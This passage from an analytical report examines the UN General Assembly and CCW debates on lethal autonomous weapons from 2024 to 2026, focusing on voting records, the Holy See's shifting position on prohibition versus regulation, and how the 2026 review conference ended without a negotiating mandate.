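Austria and 30 co-sponsors submitted the third draft that autumn. The State of Palestine was among them, but the Holy See could not join because its rights were narrower. The First Committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

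In the resolution, the Assembly asks the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the elements of an instrument that the expert group is developing, "with a view to future negotiations". It praises the group's "rolling text", a draft that the chair revises as talks proceed, and puts LAWS on the agenda for 2026. It encourages further exchanges among states but does not convene any, so the New York consultations ended after one round.

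The Assembly referred to Guterres's two-tier proposal in both resolutions but changed the wording. In 79/62 it noted his repeated calls to "urgently conclude negotiations of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations". In 80/57 it noted his calls to "commence negotiations", dropping "repeated" and "urgently". The later wording describes the treaty's contents more clearly, as "a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations", but is weaker on when states should finish it. The Assembly also added his remark that the work under the CCW is moving in the right direction.

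The Assembly noted the proposal but did not endorse it or mention 2026. Its paraphrase was still more complete than Caccia's five weeks earlier, when he described the Secretary-General as calling for a prohibition.

Opponents put the paragraph to a separate vote, and the Assembly kept it by 140 to 3, with 14 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The Assembly also kept the request to the CCW parties, by 138 to 5, with 14 abstentions. Eleven paragraphs went to separate votes, but the paragraph stressing "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" did not. This suggests that governments object more to a treaty than to a general statement about human responsibility.

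Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed the resolution as a whole. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The softer wording may have helped persuade India, which voted in favour for the first time and thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which had abstained in 2024, did not abstain again.

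The most important change was the vote of the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions. On the day of the committee vote, its delegate explained a vote against a companion resolution on military artificial intelligence by saying that Washington would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". That reasoning would apply to 80/57 too. It also marks a change of policy, because the United States had voted for a similar military AI resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

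Russia gave its reasons on 4 November. Its delegate told the committee that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons, that the weapons can be more effective than human operators and make fewer errors, and that the sponsors were pushing states towards negotiations nobody had agreed to. The delegate also opposed, in the interpreter's English, "abstruse or subjective imperatives, for instance, ethical ones". Russia was therefore rejecting the Holy See's main claim, that ethics should limit what states may build.

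Iran objected to the resolution's scope because the title refers to "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while much of the text refers to "autonomous weapons systems", a broader category. Caccia's demand for a ban is similarly unclear about which weapons it covers.

### The Assembly or the CCW

Much of the argument over the three resolutions was about where states should negotiate. The Assembly includes every UN member and decides by majority, whereas the CCW has fewer members and needs consensus. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations.

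Russia has opposed the Assembly's involvement from the start. In 2023 its delegate said the first draft was "aimed at undermining the activities" of the expert group, according to the UN verbatim record. In 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry accused the sponsors of trying to launch a parallel track in New York. It argued that the Geneva group brings together all the key states developing the technology and balances humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests.

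The third resolution met much of that objection by convening no new talks in New York and sending the work back to Geneva. Russia still voted against it. Its delegate now complained that the wording on future negotiations prejudged the group's result, and that keeping the item on the Assembly's agenda might put pressure on the group. The choice of forum was therefore only part of Russia's objection, and probably the smaller part, since Russia opposes new rules in any forum.

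A more sympathetic group of states also prefers Geneva. On 12 May 2025 Australia read a joint statement for 21 states, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). They argued that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They said the expert group has the military, technical and legal expertise and offers the best chance of an outcome that all states could accept. Countries outside the CCW can attend as observers.

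These governments have a point about participation. A majority could produce a strong treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries most able to build autonomous weapons might stay out. India and Pakistan remain outside the mine ban for similar reasons. But the search for universal acceptance can go on indefinitely, and it gives the most reluctant government the most influence over the text. In November, the United Kingdom and 14 other states added that any negotiations must take place within the CCW and not prejudge the nature of the outcome. That leaves room for a political declaration, which would not satisfy the Holy See.

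Kmentt argued for using both forums. He wanted the expert group to move to treaty negotiations as soon as possible and the Assembly to build political pressure for them. Human Rights Watch argued that the Assembly could also give more attention to ethics, human rights and proliferation, which the Geneva talks had neglected. There was also support for a treaty in Geneva, where 42 states told the expert group in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

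The Holy See has not taken a side. In its six New York statements from 2024 and 2025, it did not mention the CCW or say where states should negotiate, and it did not join the statement that Australia read. It came closest on 17 October 2025, when Caccia asked states to "make full use of every established forum" for disarmament, starting with the First Committee. He was speaking about disarmament in general, but the remark is closer to Kmentt's view than to that of the 21 states. The Holy See has used both forums itself, taking part in the May consultations as an observer while Balestrero argued its case in Geneva as the delegate of a full party.

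## The 2026 deadline and the Holy See's position paper

Caccia left New York in March 2026, before the deadline. The Holy See had asked for a moratorium on autonomous weapons that February and asked again in November, so his departure did not visibly change its position.

Monsignor Daniel Pacho, a senior official in the Vatican's Secretariat of State, made the February request to the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva forum for arms treaties that is separate from the CCW. According to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026), he regretted the decline of a diplomacy that "seeks consensus among all parties". A moratorium does little unless the leading military powers join it, and a month before Pacho spoke, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told the armed forces to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning".

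### The encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, presented his first encyclical, one of the most authoritative forms of papal teaching. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes its main sentence on weapons, in which Leo wrote that nobody may hand the choice to kill over to "opaque or automated processes" and that people must keep it under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

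The "or" makes this a strict rule. One view in the Secretary-General's 2024 report is that people can be accountable for a weapon only if they can predict and explain what it will do. Leo's rule goes further, because it would bar an automated process from making the decision to kill even if engineers understood every step of it.

PCH24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) quotes Leo's reasoning in Polish. He argued that moral judgment requires conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other human being as a person, and is not a calculation. He concluded that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

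He also wrote that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable". The US bishops put this line at the head of their guide to the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026). The line is a reply to people who expect precise machines to make war more humane, but it does not refute them, because a weapon could reduce the number of deaths in a war without making the war acceptable.

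On 30 October, two weeks before the CCW review conference, Leo appealed directly to the governments due to meet there for concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026). Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*, quotes him as also wanting "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of decisions on the use of force. Like Caccia, he called for a prohibition and a general standard of human control, and proposed no separate rules for weapons that meet that standard.

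### The position paper of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in early September with a text that defines LAWS. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. The Holy See submitted a working paper in which it starts from the group's report and argues that states should now turn what they have learned into a concrete framework. Payne (2026) dates the paper 19 November in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*.

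Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the Holy See's central demand. The Holy See repeats its call for "a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS" and adds "a clear and specific prohibition on those that target human beings" and on those whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". It also wants a legally binding agreement, with the moratorium in force while states negotiate. It revives its 2021 proposal for an international organisation for artificial intelligence, which would now supervise the development of these systems, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026).

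This is much more precise than anything the mission said in New York. The ban covers the hunting drone wherever soldiers release it, because it looks for people. A warship's automatic gun does not target people, so it is banned only where its use is likely to kill someone by accident. That is probably not the case on the open sea, but it might be in a narrow strait under a busy airline route. A treaty written this way would prohibit certain uses of a weapon as well as certain types of weapon.

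The clause on accidents is also stricter than existing humanitarian law, which allows an attack that a commander expects to kill civilians if the harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage. Read literally, the clause would bar autonomous weapons from carrying out any such attack. InfoVaticana's paraphrase is stricter still, since it describes a ban on systems that "can" cause accidental victims, and almost any explosive weapon can cause them.

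Neither category clearly covers a munition that circles over a battlefield and attacks only tanks. It recognises vehicles, not people, but it does not kill their crews by accident. Leo's principle would forbid it because a machine has made a lethal decision, but the paper's prohibition might not. This is probably the hard case that matters most to armies. The Ottawa Convention has the same gap for anti-vehicle mines.

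### The paper's reasons

Much of the paper's reasoning comes from the encyclical, including the argument that moral judgment is not calculation. The Holy See applies this argument to two duties in humanitarian law, telling fighters from civilians and keeping harm in proportion, and holds that both require human virtues that no machine can replace. The argument is more convincing for proportionality. Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so someone has to judge how many deaths a given advantage justifies. Telling a tank from a bus is closer to ordinary classification, which software can do with varying accuracy.

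Even for proportionality, a commander can make some of the judgment in advance by choosing a place with few civilians and limiting how long the weapon runs. This supports regulating a weapon, at least where conditions are unlikely to change before it fires.

The Holy See also objects that artificial intelligence has made war faster and more impersonal by reducing victims to data, and that it separates those who decide from the human consequences of their decisions. A contributor to the ICRC's blog had similarly written in August that the person who authorises an autonomous weapon never has to "look the killing in the eye". But the crew of a long-range missile does not see its victims either, so this is an objection to distance in war as much as to autonomy. The Holy See has a further reason to care about distance, arguing that making peace and rebuilding afterwards depend partly on how the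 two sides fought.

PCH24.pl reports the Holy See's more practical warning that relying too heavily on automatic assessments can weaken a person's independent judgment, even when that person is formally in charge. If software proposes forty targets an hour and an officer approves each one after a glance, a human has made every decision. The system may therefore not count as a LAWS, but the officer's control is hardly "self-aware". The new wording addresses this case directly, though the older demand for "adequate, meaningful and consistent" supervision could also be read to cover it.

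The paper's warning about escalation bears most directly on the two-tier question. The Holy See fears that the algorithms of opposing forces could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a conflict beyond control. This could happen without any weapon that targets people. If two navies sent out unmanned boats programmed to fire only on other unmanned boats, the fighting could spread to crewed ships before either commander understood what was happening. A ban on weapons that target people would not prevent this, but it might be prevented by limiting where the boats may operate and requiring that someone can call them off. If the Holy See takes this danger seriously, it also needs rules for the weapons it does not want to ban.

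### Three wordings compared

The Holy See Mission in New York repeated only the first of Guterres's two tiers. Holy See Mission (2025) later omitted even the condition about human control.

| | Guterres, 2023 | New York mission, 2023–2025 | Position paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the treaty would prohibit | LAWS that lack human control "and" cannot comply with humanitarian law | LAWS that lack human control; in May 2025, LAWS in general | LAWS that target people or can be expected to cause accidental casualties |
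| All other autonomous weapons | Regulation | No proposal | Regulation by implication |
| Hunting drone over an empty desert | Arguably outside the ban | Inside the ban | Inside the ban |
| Warship's anti-missile gun | Regulated | Outside the ban if the crew controls it; unclear in May 2025 | Outside the ban where nobody expects accidental deaths |

The paper shifts the basis for prohibition from a weapon's lack of control to what the weapon attacks and whom it may harm. This brings the Holy See's position close to that of the ICRC, which also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Guterres had been moving in the same direction. In a joint statement with the ICRC's president in August 2026, quoted by Silverman, he renewed the call for "specific prohibitions and restrictions" and described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral red line.

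### Does the Holy See endorse regulating the rest?

In the sentence stating its central demand, the Holy See endorses regulation only by implication. It calls for a moratorium on all LAWS but a prohibition on only two kinds, a distinction that would be pointless if it wanted to ban them all. The other kinds would therefore become lawful again once a treaty replaced the moratorium, and a state that insists on responsible human control is unlikely to want them allowed without rules.

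Two journalists attribute more to the paper. InfoVaticana writes that the treaty would prohibit the two kinds and regulate the rest, which is the two-tier approach. Payne writes of a binding agreement to regulate and control autonomous weapons. Both descriptions are paraphrases, so they are weaker evidence than a quotation. InfoVaticana also says that the proposal has two levels, meaning the moratorium and the treaty, not the two tiers.

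Merlo reported that Balestrero asked in March 2024 for talks on both prohibition and regulation. Aleteia's *Holy See calls on UN to end AI weapons development* (2024) reports that in August he also accepted research into what autonomous weapons can do, as a way of identifying systems that conflict with humanitarian law. Both positions also suggest that he did not want to eliminate every such weapon.

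Together, this is good evidence that the Holy See supports two tiers in substance, but the evidence comes from Geneva. Caccia's speeches in New York gave no reason to think so.

The difference affects what a treaty would permit. If the Holy See explicitly endorses regulation, a navy could keep its automatic gun, provided it limited where and when the gun operated and had a sailor ready to switch it off. An army might keep a tank-hunting munition on similar terms. If the endorsement is only implied, the same weapons could remain, but the conditions would be unspecified. A government could then claim the Holy See's support for very weak rules, such as a promise to have its own lawyers review each new weapon.

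If the Holy See does not endorse regulation at all, the result depends on what it means by LAWS. Under the ICRC's broad definition, the mission's request of May 2025 would ban both the ship's gun and the hunting drone. If LAWS are only the weapons that nobody controls, the ban would not cover the gun and the treaty would contain no rules for it, which is less than Guterres asked for. Both results look unlikely given PCH24.pl's summary of the paper, in which to "disarm" technology means to accept that some technical possibilities should be stopped or placed under common limits.

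The moratorium remains the hardest part to defend. Unless states exempt established missile defences, they would have to switch off the ship's gun during the negotiations, even though the Holy See apparently does not want to ban it. The Holy See could avoid the problem by limiting the moratorium to the weapons it wants to prohibit.

### How the review conference ended

The conference produced neither a treaty nor a mandate to negotiate one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail how the text became weaker. Løvold works for Lex International and plainly wants a treaty, but news agencies describe the same result.

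Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By the evening of Thursday, 19 November, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. The Holy See's paper has the same date, so it can hardly have changed the course of the talks.

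Supporters of a treaty gave up one point after another during Friday night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This wording kept both tiers but no longer guaranteed that the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

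The chair, Julien Thöni, said the 128 participating states would start drafting over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a binding ban. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the result as a commitment to develop rules by 2028. This somewhat overstates the result, because the states did not agree on what the instrument should contain. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding.

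Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline, and CNA also attributes the weaker text to opposition from both. But the specific objections in Løvold's account of the last night all came from Russia. Sources in the corridors told him that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, in which case better drafting would not have saved the proposal.

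The 2026 deadline passed before states had decided whether to have a treaty or whether it would prohibit anything. Russia and the United States can each veto the next step, and formally so can the Holy See. In February Pacho had defended a diplomacy that seeks consensus among all parties, but in November a small minority used the consensus rule to remove the prohibitions that the Holy See had sought in Geneva.

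Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. The General Assembly is the obvious alternative, and support there remained broad. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in favour of that autumn's resolution, up from 156 a year earlier (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).
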